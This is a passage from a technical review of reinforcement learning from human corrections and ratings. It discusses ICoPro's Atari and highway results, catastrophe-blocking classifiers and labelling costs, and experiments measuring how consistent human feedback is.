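| Frostbite (2,000 / 8,000) | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,207 | 3,368 | 4,818 |
| Alien (2,000 / 8,000) | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,067 | 1,737 | 2,360 |
| Ms. Pac-Man (2,000 / 8,000) | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 2,559 | 3,188 |
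| Hero (8,000 / 16,000) | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 17,863 | 23,344 |

The gain was largest in Boxing. With 500 labels, ICoPro averaged 61.4, close to the labeller's 66.1, while an agent trained on reward alone scored 2.0 and one trained on the same number of corrections without reward scored 17.9. Quadrupling the number of labels barely changed ICoPro's average but reduced the standard deviation across five runs from 23.9 to 2.5.

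Jiang and colleagues count ICoPro as matching the labeller when its average score is within one standard deviation of the labeller's. By that test, it matched the labeller in six of the seven games with the larger budget and in four with the smaller one. The test is lenient when the labeller's scores vary a lot. In Alien, the labeller averaged 2,909, but ICoPro would pass with any average above about 2,000.

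The exception with the larger budget was Hero, which has 18 possible actions and long games. The agent performed worse than its labeller even with 16,000 labels, and with 8,000 it performed worse than the agent that had no labels. So adding corrections to a reward can make an agent worse, even when the labeller plays much better than the agent.

The reward also mattered less in some games than in others. Behaviour cloning on the 8,000 labels matched ICoPro's score of 2,360 in Alien and came close to ICoPro in Ms. Pac-Man. Combining the labels with the reward helped most in Boxing, Seaquest and Hero, where behaviour cloning alone did poorly.

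Removing parts of the method gave mixed results too. In Boxing with 500 labels, the score fell from 61.4 to 40.6 without pseudo-labels and to 19.4 without the second phase. In Hero with 16,000 labels, dropping the second phase cut the score from 23,344 to 8,398. But in Battlezone with the smaller number of labels, the agent did slightly better without the second phase, and in highway driving neither part made much difference. The two parts seem to help mainly in hard games with few labels.

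Highway driving tests the idea behind ICoPro more fairly than the Atari games do. In the Atari games, the labeller had trained on the same reward as the agent, which was +1 or −1 whenever the game's score changed, so the corrections gave the agent a faster way to reach a goal that the reward already described. In highway driving, Jiang and colleagues gave the agent five different rewards, one of which they had used to train the labeller. Of the other four, one left out lane changes, one dropped the penalty for driving slowly, and two counted only crashes. Agents that learned from reward alone drove very differently depending on the reward, but with corrections they approached the labeller's driving under all five.

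The researchers then used a more cautious scripted labeller. It drove more slowly than the first, preferred the lanes on the right, and crashed in 2% of drives rather than 10%. ICoPro again came closer to the labeller's driving than the methods they compared it with. This suggests that even a small share of corrections can teach a driving style, at least when the labeller's preferences are fully consistent.

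### 375 labels against 10,000

In Pong, the agent needed 375 labels to reach its labeller's score, which was the maximum. Jiang and colleagues compare this with 10,000 for an earlier method from *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021). Much of the gap comes from how the two studies used their labels.

İlhan and colleagues also used a trained agent as the labeller. From the start of training, their learning agent requested an action from the labeller at every step and took it, until it reached a preset limit of 10,000 answers. It then trained a separate network to imitate those answers, and during later exploration it reused the imitated advice in situations the network recognised. In Pong it reused advice about 72,600 times, and 68% of those actions matched what the labeller would have chosen. Its final score was 13.4, compared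 with 6.7 for an agent that used each answer only once and −2.8 for one with no advice.

The researchers therefore chose 10,000 labels as a budget in advance and did not look for the smallest number that would work. Even with that many labels, the agent did not reach a perfect score. The two studies also built on different learning algorithms, and the older algorithm was simpler. The differences are smaller in the other two games that both studies used, with 2,000 labels against 10,000 in the road-crossing game Freeway and 8,000 against 10,000 in the racing game Enduro.

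A labeller would have had to watch almost as much play with ICoPro as with the earlier method. Each of the 375 labels came from a 25-step clip, for a total of 9,375 steps, compared with 10,000 for the earlier method. ICoPro would still be less work for a person, because it requires fewer decisions and marking one action in a clip is easier than naming an action at every step.

### When the corrections are wrong

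Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of bad labelling. In the first, the script picked the right step to correct but named a random action in a set share of corrections. ICoPro still performed well in highway driving, Boxing and Seaquest as long as fewer than 25% of the corrections were random. At 50%, the agent did worse but could still do much better than a player that acted at random half the time.

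Random actions are sometimes right by chance. The highway car has five actions, so when 25% of corrections are random, about 80% of all corrections still match the scripted action. In Boxing and Seaquest, which have 18 actions, about 76% do.

The second kind of bad labeller was a weaker player, which could choose the wrong step as well as the wrong action. Agents generally did worse with worse labellers, but in Boxing and Seaquest, some pairs of labellers with clearly different scores trained agents that performed about equally well. In Pong, the weakest labeller scored about −15, but its agent still reached more than +10, presumably because the reward in Pong is a reliable guide to winning.

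More labels from a weak player could make the result worse, whereas more labels with random errors did not necessarily do so. This fits the calculation by Sriraman and colleagues, in which errors spread over many actions do much less damage than the same error repeated. A weak player keeps making the same mistakes, so a larger label budget mostly teaches the agent those mistakes more firmly. People running such a system with human labellers may not know which kind of error the labellers make, and so may not know whether more labels will help or harm.

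Changing how the agent interprets a correction may also help. *From Action Labels to Sets* treats each correction as indicating a set of acceptable actions. It reports results close to those of the best existing methods when labels are accurate, and much more robust learning when they are noisy.

### When wrong advice takes effect at once

An older experiment suggests much less tolerance. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) simulated a robot that must wipe both halves of a table and move a cup out of the way. The task has 53 situations and seven actions, such as picking up an object, moving the hand left or wiping. The reward is +1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake that ends the attempt, such as wiping where the cup stands, and −0.01 for every other step. A trained agent gave advice on 25% of steps, chosen at random, and the robot carried it out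 immediately.

When 75% or 80% of the advice was correct, the robot did about as well as one with no advice. At 95%, it did nearly as well as with perfect advice. Under the consistency formula, a rating that is right 80% of the time gives odds of four to one. That is useful information, so the lack of benefit at 80% needs explaining.

The main reason is probably that wrong advice in this task has immediate consequences. Suppose an attempt takes 15 steps. With advice on a quarter of the steps and 80% accuracy, each step has a 5% chance of wrong advice, and only 46% of attempts contain none. At 95% accuracy, the share rises to 83%. Some wrong advice only wastes a step, but some ends the attempt. In ICoPro, by contrast, a wrong correction changes a Q-value, and the game carries on as before. The agent may never act on the correction, or may try it once and learn that it was wrong.

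The two studies also measured performance differently. Cruz and colleagues plotted the reward the robot collected while the adviser was still interfering, so an attempt ruined by bad advice lowered the score even if the robot learned something from it. Jiang and colleagues tested their agents without the labeller. A robot trained on 80% correct advice might have done better in that kind of test.

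The experiments also differed in when the agent received feedback. ICoPro's script searches each clip for the worst mistake, so even a somewhat noisy correction is applied where it can help most. The cleaning robot's adviser gave advice at random moments, often when the robot was about to do the right thing anyway and advice could only be redundant or harmful.

This also explains why more advice did not help. With 75% correct advice, the robot's reward tended to fall slightly as the advice became more frequent. If the adviser in the 15-step example gave advice at every step with 80% accuracy, fewer than 4% of attempts would be free of wrong advice. Cruz and colleagues also varied how often the robot followed advice. A few reliable corrections helped more than many doubtful ones. A robot that ignored three quarters of poor advice did better than one that always followed it. With perfect advice,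 a robot that ignored the same share still clearly beat one without an adviser, although it acted on advice in only about 6% of its steps.

The best adviser had earned less reward in its own training than another candidate. That other candidate had learned the short way to finish the task and averaged a reward of 0.11 per attempt, while the best adviser had explored both the short and the long way and averaged slightly below zero. It taught better because the other candidate had never visited some of the situations that learners got into and could not give useful advice about them. ICoPro's labellers may have had the same weakness, since they were also agents that had learned the game by playing it. This could be one reason why a labeller's score did not always predict how well its agent would do.

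A different kind of advice gave results between those of the two studies. In *Complex Model Transformations* (title shortened), researchers attached an artificial level of uncertainty to advice about the situations in a task.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) reports that a script advising on every situation raised the agent's total reward from 698 to 9,900 when its advice carried no uncertainty. The reward was 7,974 at an uncertainty of 0.4 and 1,502 at 0.8. When a person advised on about 5% of situations, the reward was 8,051 with no uncertainty but 2,135 at 0.4, so the sparser advice lost much of its benefit at a lower level of uncertainty. These uncertainty values are not rates of wrong labels, so they can't be compared with the 80% and 95% for the cleaning robot.

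### What a script leaves out

Researchers still describe simulated labellers with a couple of numbers. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) tested a way of storing advice and reusing it in similar situations. Their advisers were trained networks that gave advice on half of all steps, with either 100% or 90% accuracy. Liang and Cruz note that how often people give advice varies by task, and they use a fixed rate as a reference point.

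This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, because every algorithm gets the same labeller, but it provides very little information about workload. A script has no working time, so such a study can measure effort only by the number of labels. If a person needed 20 seconds (an invented figure) to study a clip and mark an action, the 500 labels for Boxing would take just under three hours and the 16,000 for Hero about 89 hours. Labelling Hero would mean more than two weeks of full-time work for one training run, and the person would probably not label as well on the last day as on the first.

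Scripts also avoid the hardest part of a person's job, which is noticing the mistake. ICoPro's labeller finds the worst mistake in a clip by comparing Q-values to several decimal places. It also labels every clip, whereas a person who sees nothing wrong will give no label. Because a script uses one fixed set of Q-values throughout, its labelling criteria don't change during training, and there is no second labeller to disagree with it. Researchers can add random errors, but they have to decide what the errors look like, and people's real mistakes may follow a different pattern.

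The Boxing labeller had trained for 10 million steps to help another agent learn in 500,000. Nobody who already had such a player would need the second agent, so the experiments are useful only because the scripted labellers stand in for people. This makes the trial with people more important than its size would suggest.

### The trial with people

Jiang and colleagues collected fewer than 500 human corrections in each of Pong, Seaquest and highway driving. The labellers read a page of instructions and watched an example video, but did not have to play first. They then worked through clips on a screen that showed the video beside the individual steps.

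The clearest result came from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and picks up divers. The training reward gave no points for picking up divers, but people were told to save them. The agent trained on their corrections rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game after 100,000 training steps, compared with 1.9 for the scripted labeller after 4.6 million. An agent that only imitated the same corrections rescued 2.1.

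The comparison with the script is less impressive than it sounds, because the script had learned from the reward that ignored divers. Little in its training encouraged collecting them, apart from the game's rule that a submarine loses a life if it surfaces without one. The result still supports the claim that a few hundred corrections can teach an agent a goal missing from its reward.

In highway driving, labellers were asked to aim for as much speed as possible without crashing, and to overtake where possible. The reward penalised only crashes. The agent trained with both corrections and reward averaged a speed of 29.0, near the top of the allowed range of 19 to 30, and crashed in 22% of its test drives. An agent that imitated the same corrections without the reward averaged 27.9 and crashed in 41% of drives, so adding the reward made the car much safer without slowing it down. Jiang and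 colleagues emphasise that reward alone never produced such fast overtaking. But the agent also crashed about twice as often as their first scripted labeller, which averaged 24.0, and the instructions had covered safety as well as speed.

In Pong, the agent trained with fewer than 500 human labels scored 7.8, while pure imitation of the same labels scored −11.3. With scripted corrections, 375 labels were enough for a perfect 21. The runs may have differed in other ways, including their length, and the people were not necessarily aiming for the highest score. In their 2024 preprint, Jiang and colleagues say the agent trained by people played more like a human, meeting the ball with a larger part of the paddle, where the script preferred the corner. They support this with example frames and videos, but nobody rated the two styles blind.

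The same preprint covered only Pong and highway driving, so Seaquest was added later. Neither version reports how many people gave the corrections, how long a label took or how much the labellers agreed. The scores could reflect one careful colleague or several people with different habits. The label count alone doesn't show how long the work took, because people could also pass clips without correcting them. If they corrected one clip in four, 500 labels would mean they reviewed 2,000 clips.

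## One person watching every frame in Atari games

Jiang and colleagues did not report how long their labellers worked, but an older Atari study, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), did. The researchers wanted an agent to learn a game without ever causing a "catastrophe", meaning anything its labeller considered unacceptable, so a person had to check every action before it took effect. The researchers recorded how long this took and estimated how long it would take in harder games.

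### How a classifier took over from the labeller

Saunders and Sastry watched the games themselves, for about four to four and a half hours per game, and slowed them down to have time to react. At each frame the agent proposed an action. If the labeller judged the action catastrophic, they replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for proposing it. The correction took effect at once, but the labeller used it only for catastrophes and let merely poor moves through.

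Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined their own. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A labeller with no skill at the game can prevent all of these at the last moment, for instance by moving the paddle up. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle.

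The program recorded every frame, the proposed action and whether the labeller had blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained a classifier to predict the labeller's decisions. The classifier replaced the labeller for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at normal speed. Because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm, the researchers set the classifier to block actions even when its confidence was fairly low.

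The classifier learned only when to step in, so the researchers supplied simple rules for what to do instead. In Pong it always substituted "up", and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner it only rejected the action, and the agent had to choose again, which is closer to evaluative feedback than to a correction.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe, while agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. Evans reports in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides on the project, that the Pong agent ended with a slightly lower score because the classifier blocked some safe moves.

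The researchers also tried the Pong classifier on agents whose play was not in its training data. Some had different networks, one used a different learning algorithm, and one had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier blocked every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game. Four hours of labelling could therefore serve many experiments. But Saunders and colleagues report this test only for Pong, where the rule is essentially a line across the screen.

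### Why penalties alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues tested whether penalties could teach an agent to stop causing catastrophes after a few, which would be simpler than blocking them. They blocked catastrophes at first and later only penalised them. In Pong and Road Runner they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could win in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped completely.

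In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of what happens there, and the network gradually loses what it learned about the zone as it trains on other situations. To check this, they counted how often a blocked agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe, and found that it did so about once every 80 games during normal training.

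The agent picks its actions partly at random, which could explain some of those attempts. But when the researchers made it always take its most probable action, the rate of attempts rose from 0.012 to 0.079 per game. Switching off learning while keeping the random choice cut the rate to 0.003, and making both changes cut it to zero. While the agent was still learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

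A person or a classifier therefore has to keep checking the agent for as long as training continues, even after it has learned the rule. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, or 0.36 seconds per frame. The agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level, which would take 500 hours to label at that rate, but they give the figure as 125 hours. The agent chose an action only once every four frames, so they may have counted frames in one place and decisions in the other. On either figure, the classifier saved more than 95% of the time a person would have spent watching.

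### The cost of a useful label

The time a labeller spends is the time per label multiplied by the number of labels. Most of those labels say "safe", however, and the classifier also needs enough examples of catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues therefore split the number of labels into two parts:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $C$ is the total watching time, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and 120 examples were enough. $C$ is therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

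The agent attempted catastrophes this often only because it was new to the game. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. The labeller stopped at about 20,000 frames, and so watched only while mistakes were common.

Now suppose the agent had already learned to avoid such zones in a similar game, but the researchers still wanted a classifier because they could not be sure it would avoid them in the new one. Collecting the same 120 examples would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is 111 days of continuous watching, or 333 eight-hour days.

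| Pong agent | Time per label | Observations per catastrophe | Watching time per catastrophe | Time for 120 catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the game | 0.8 s | 166 | 2.2 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Rarely errs | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 22 hours | 111 days |
| Rarely errs, very fast labeller | 0.1 s | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 14 days |

As the agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so the person has to watch for longer to give each useful label. The same is true of any system in which a person waits for mistakes, including takeover systems such as HG-DAgger.

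The 111-day figure is rough. The 0.1 seconds in the last row is the researchers' own lower limit for human speed. Evans also shows an earlier draft in which the trained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 10,000 frames, which would reduce the 111 days to 11. The figure could also be too low, because the formula doesn't account for mistakes the labeller misses. A labeller who waits 22 hours for the next mistake may well overlook it, and one who overlooks half of them needs twice as long to collect 120.

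### Twenty minutes of checking labels

The first Road Runner classifier often failed in situations unlike those in its training data, and the agent died 0.002 times per frame. Saunders and colleagues then looked for mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames, spent 20 minutes correcting them and trained the classifier again. The death rate fell to 0.0001, a twentyfold reduction with about 7% more labelling time.

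In 20 minutes, the researchers reviewed some episodes and looked for frames where the classifier disagreed with the label. Rechecking every frame in that time would have meant judging about 17 per second. They don't report how many labels were wrong. They also made only one before-and-after comparison, and a second round of training can turn out better by chance.

A few wrong labels could still plausibly have had a large effect. Only 120 of roughly 20,000 labels in Pong marked a catastrophe. If the proportion in Road Runner was similar, a dozen missed catastrophes would have removed a tenth of the most important examples and taught the classifier that those actions were safe. The corrections also give a little evidence about consistency, since the two people who made up the rule did not always apply it correctly.

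### Extrapolating to harder games

Saunders and colleagues chose Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores many connected rooms, as a harder case. If walking off a ledge counts as a catastrophe, the classifier needs examples from every room with a ledge, and agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. The researchers estimated that watching those frames would take at least a year, while Evans estimates three years. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break, or more than seven and a half years of eight-hour days with no days off.

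The arithmetic is sound, but the estimate depends on how many examples the classifier needs and how quickly agents learn, and both are uncertain. The figure of 120 examples comes from one very simple rule, and in Road Runner even 20,000 labelled frames did not produce a reliable classifier, so a varied game could require much more human work than estimated. Agents' learning speed has also changed a great deal since 2017.

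The formula also leaves out catastrophes that nobody can prevent at the last moment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested a version of the method on a simulated puck that had to avoid a barrier. The method worked when the puck could stop at once, but not when it had to start braking several steps ahead. More labels of the same kind would not have solved this. Their own system used a learned model of the environment to look several steps ahead, and it had almost no collisions in either case.

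### Which savings later work has achieved

Saunders and colleagues proposed several ways to reduce the labour, including using agents that learn from less experience. Such agents have improved greatly. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained agents on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each, equivalent to about two hours of play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average person, the middle half of their scores averaged 0.96. At 0.8 seconds per step, a labeller could watch one agent's entire training in about 22 hours, or three working days. For games like these, the labeller might not need a classifier unless training runs longer.

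None of those 26 games needs advanced exploration. Montezuma's Revenge does, and its first level alone has 24 rooms. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) gave each agent 15 million decisions, or 60 million frames, to explore the game. Watching that much play at 0.8 seconds per decision would take a person about 139 days without a break. The method also restarts the game from saved positions, which is impossible with a real car.

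Faster learning can even increase the labelling time a classifier requires, because the agent soon stops making the mistakes needed to train the classifier. Saunders and colleagues proposed deliberately seeking out catastrophes, which they had already done on a small scale in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left in that game. Once the labeller had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier for many games and never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples there would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games in the centre or on the right, and the labelling took about four hours.

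Xu and colleagues used the same idea with simulated robots. They sometimes started the agent next to an obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to stay away too soon. This approach suits a simulator, where a collision does no damage. Their labellers gave evaluative feedback by marking whether a situation was dangerous, which took only about 0.1 seconds per label. The work took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot.

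When the real environment is dangerous, a program can learn a simulator first. In Rahtz, Varma and colleagues' *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), 20 paid contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring a 3D arena while trying to avoid its dangers. The program learned from their recordings to generate video of what would follow from any series of actions. It then produced clips that its current reward model scored as especially good or bad, and a contractor rated them by drawing a curve of how well things were going at each moment. This rating, again a form of evaluative feedback, took 10 hours over two rounds. The method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, and nearly all of them were contractors' mistakes while exploring.

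Another proposal was to train the classifier on fewer labels. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) did this in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, using a small grid world where the agent must stay out of the water. When a labeller blocked an action, the agent had to choose another. The classifier was right 78% of the time when trained on 1,000 labelled steps from an ordinary agent, and 89% of the time when trained on the same number from an agent that planned ahead using a learned model, probably because the planning agent got into a wider range of situations. With the classifier, the planning agent fell into the water 22 times during training, compared with 157 for the ordinary one. Planning explains part of that difference, since without a classifier the planning agent fell in 100 times and the ordinary one 188 times.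 Even the combination of planning and a classifier did not come close to eliminating catastrophes, in a world far simpler than Road Runner.

The labeller could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) analyses a rule under which the agent acts alone in situations close to those it has already asked about and otherwise asks for help. The rule fails if the agent mistakes a new danger for a familiar situation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, without assumptions about the labeller's policy, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Robot-gated systems use practical versions of the idea without formal guarantees.

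On real robots, the closest successor to the classifier is a model that predicts human takeovers. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* to steer a robot hand away from situations where the labeller would probably take over. In a drawer-opening task, this cut the share of steps under human control late in training from 11.3% to 1.8%. But the labeller remained at the controls throughout, as in the system by Lin and colleagues. In Atari, the labeller could leave after the first few hours, although the Road Runner agent kept dying afterwards.

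### Two labellers who designed the study

Saunders later argued, in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), that in many situations checking whether an action is safe is easier than specifying the best one. The Atari labelling times are consistent with this, but the labellers, Saunders and Sastry, had chosen the rules themselves. They knew exactly where the forbidden zone began and what the classifier needed, and they had a personal interest in the result. Someone who learned the rule from a page of instructions might take longer to judge frames near the edge of the zone, or place the edge somewhere else.

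The researchers do not report which of the two labelled which frames, or whether both labelled any of the same ones, so the study provides no measure of agreement between them. They did not include a workload questionnaire either, so there is no record of how tiring the work was. A four-hour session is also far too short to show how someone would perform over 333 working days, when nearly every frame is safe and the next mistake may be days away.

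## Experiments on how consistently people give feedback

Unlike the two-person Atari study, experiments with larger groups have measured how much people agree with one another and how consistent each person is, mostly for ratings and less often for corrections. They also found that people's judgment of an action depends on what they saw the agent do earlier.

### Rating the same step after different histories

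In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the participant gave evaluative feedback rather than a correction by moving a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ran from an electric shock to praise and treats.

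Each participant watched three walks by a dog that followed a script and did not learn. In the first two walks, one group saw a "bad" dog go straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog take a detour around them, and another saw a "good" dog take the shortest clean route. In the third walk, every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step.

| Dog's earlier walks | Mean rating of the step | Median |
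|---|---|---|
| Through the green | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest clean route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the bad dog tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. The first two groups differed by 28 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The other two groups did not differ reliably from each other. Ratings varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

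Tiredness can't explain this result, because everyone had watched the same number of walks. It could explain why other researchers had already found that people give less praise as training goes on. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told participants beforehand whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the ratings reflect what people were told as well as what they saw.

### COACH: feedback as a comparison

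If an agent assumes that each action has one true rating, it will take these changes for mistakes. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people are instead rating how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average Q-value of the actions available in situation $s$, weighted by how often the agent chooses each of them.

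Suppose a car is catching up with a slow lorry. Carrying on has a Q-value of 0.2, slowing down 0.6 and overtaking 1.0. Early in training, the agent carries on 90% of the time and takes each of the other two actions 5% of the time, so $V$ is 0.26. Later, it overtakes 90% of the time and takes each of the other two actions 5% of the time, so $V$ is 0.94.

| Action | Q-value | Advantage early in training | Advantage later |
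|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.2 | −0.06 | −0.74 |
| Slow down | 0.6 | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Overtake | 1.0 | +0.74 | +0.06 |

Slowing down deserves praise at first, when it improves on the agent's usual behaviour, but criticism once the agent has learned something better. Praise for overtaking fades to almost nothing once the agent overtakes reliably, which also reduces the labeller's work.

The learning rule built on this idea is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each action, the agent changes the parameters $\theta$ of its policy $\pi$ by

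$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where $f$ is the labeller's feedback and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The fraction is the direction that makes the action more likely, scaled up for rare actions because the agent gets fewer chances to learn about them. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. TAMER, by contrast, fits one rating to each action in each situation. When a labeller stops praising an action the agent has mastered, TAMER can conclude that the action has become worse, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that unlearned a behaviour for this reason.

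They proved that COACH reaches a locally best policy if the feedback equals the advantage. However, a person can't see the agent's action probabilities and has to guess them from its behaviour. People also typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. The researchers taught five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would make 6 to 24 more decisions before the feedback arrived. COACH therefore applies feedback to a decision a fixed number of steps back, and more weakly to those before it.

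The dog experiment only partly supports this account. The detour had an advantage of zero for a dog that had always taken it, yet people punished it at least as severely as they did after seeing the good dog. They may have been comparing the step with the shortest route as well as with the dog's own habits, or punishing a lack of progress.

A correction should be less sensitive to the agent's habits than a rating is. In the example, the right correction for slowing down is "overtake" both early and late. But the labeller's standards could still affect whether they correct the agent at all.

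### Contrast with a better agent

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, studied how people's standards affect their feedback, using 900 Mechanical Turk workers in six trials. Each person watched two clips of agents playing an Atari game and rated each from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The first clip showed a weak, middling or expert agent, depending on the group, and the second always showed a middling one.

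In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people rated the middling player lower after watching an expert and higher after watching a weak player, compared with the rating that the remaining group gave to its first clip. As a rough estimate from the published test statistics, a randomly chosen person who had just watched an expert would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person from the remaining group about 63% to 66% of the time, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. A person who had just watched a weak player would give the higher rating about 66% to 69% of the time.

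This is a moderate shift. When the researchers showed the game's score in Pong, the effect of seeing an expert first was no longer statistically significant, though the effect of seeing a weak player remained. The contrast disappeared when the Pong agent being rated was 80% of the way through its training. Each of the three main trials recruited 150 people, but the researchers analyzed only 99 to 115 after removing those who failed questions about the task.

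Ramesh and colleagues then trained agents in four Atari games with simulated labellers that underrated them on the basis of past performance. Scores fell by up to 98%, which shows that a steady bias in one direction can do great damage. But the researchers designed that bias, and the people in their experiment rated only two clips each, so the study can't show whether the raters' bias would build up in the same way over thousands of ratings.

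MacGlashan and colleagues regard this sensitivity to earlier behaviour as useful, while Ramesh and colleagues regard it as a distortion. Both can be right, depending on which agent the labeller watched before. A rating that compares an agent with its own past shows whether the agent is improving. But if the labeller has just spent an hour with a better agent, the lower ratings don't measure the current agent's progress. Labellers who switch between agents during the day would be especially prone to this distortion.

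### Rating the same clip twice

A more direct way to measure consistency is to show people the same thing again without telling them. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) did this with 90 Mechanical Turk workers. Each watched 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then the same 100 clips again. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and half gave a number from 0 to 10. Three robotics researchers who tried the task beforehand did not notice the repetition.

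People who clicked "good" or "bad" gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of clips. Those who gave numbers repeated the same one for only 25.2%, but came within one point for 58.2% and within two points for 77.7%. Yu and colleagues conclude that numbers are about as consistent as "good" and "bad" if small differences are ignored. But two points is a generous allowance on an 11-point scale. Two numbers picked at random would fall that close together 40% of the time, and two random clicks would match 50% of the time.

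The 76.3% agreement can be used to estimate $C$, the probability that a label is right in Griffith and colleagues' model. Two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if a labeller's errors in the two rounds are independent, the rate of agreement is $C^2 + (1-C)^2$. This gives a $C$ of about 0.86. The true figure could be lower, because a person who makes the same mistake twice also agrees with themselves. The task was also very simple, with each clip showing one movement of a few centimetres.

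Some of the inconsistency was drift. By the researchers' measure, 74 of the 90 participants became noticeably more generous or stricter in the second round, 48 of them more generous. But for people who clicked "good" or "bad", the threshold was a net change of more than five clips in 100, which a person who randomly changed their mind about 24 clips would cross about 30% of the time. The statistical tests are a better guide. They showed a reliable change in 15 of the 45 people who clicked and 27 of the 45 who gave numbers.

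Differences between people were larger. The average participant's overall pattern of answers differed reliably from those of 58% of the others in the group that answered "good" or "bad", and from those of 84% in the group that gave numbers. These comparisons mostly show how generous people were. Two people could each call half of the clips good while disagreeing about every clip, and the test would show no difference. Generosity is also easier to correct for than disagreement about which actions are good. Yu and colleagues wrote a program that rescales each person's numbers and separates them into positive and negative. Robots trained on the rescaled numbers did better than robots trained on "good" and "bad".

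### Who trains a good agent

In Zhang, Ji and colleagues' *GUIDE* (2024), 50 untrained people each gave about ten minutes of feedback to agents in three games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze and chasing an opponent. They rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale. Beforehand, they took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes.

In the two maze games, agents trained with the average participant's ratings clearly beat agents trained on reward alone. The 15 people with the best test scores trained better agents than the group as a whole, and scores on the two puzzles about fitting and rotating shapes best predicted how well a person's agent performed. The strength of the relationship between test scores and agent performance is unclear because the paper reports a correlation coefficient greater than 1, which is impossible.

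Some of the differences between people may have come from timing. The program assumed that everyone responded two seconds late in bowling and one second late in the other games, based on the researchers' own tests. If a participant took longer, the program attached their rating to the wrong action, so good judgement would look like noise. That would fit the finding that people with quicker reactions trained better agents in the chasing game, which was the fastest. The program did not measure each person's delay first, although a system could do so.

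A later version, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), handles changes in one person's ratings separately from differences between people. It turns each person's ratings into preferences to reduce the effect of drift, then combines the models of different people by voting.

### Correcting a good robot and a poor one

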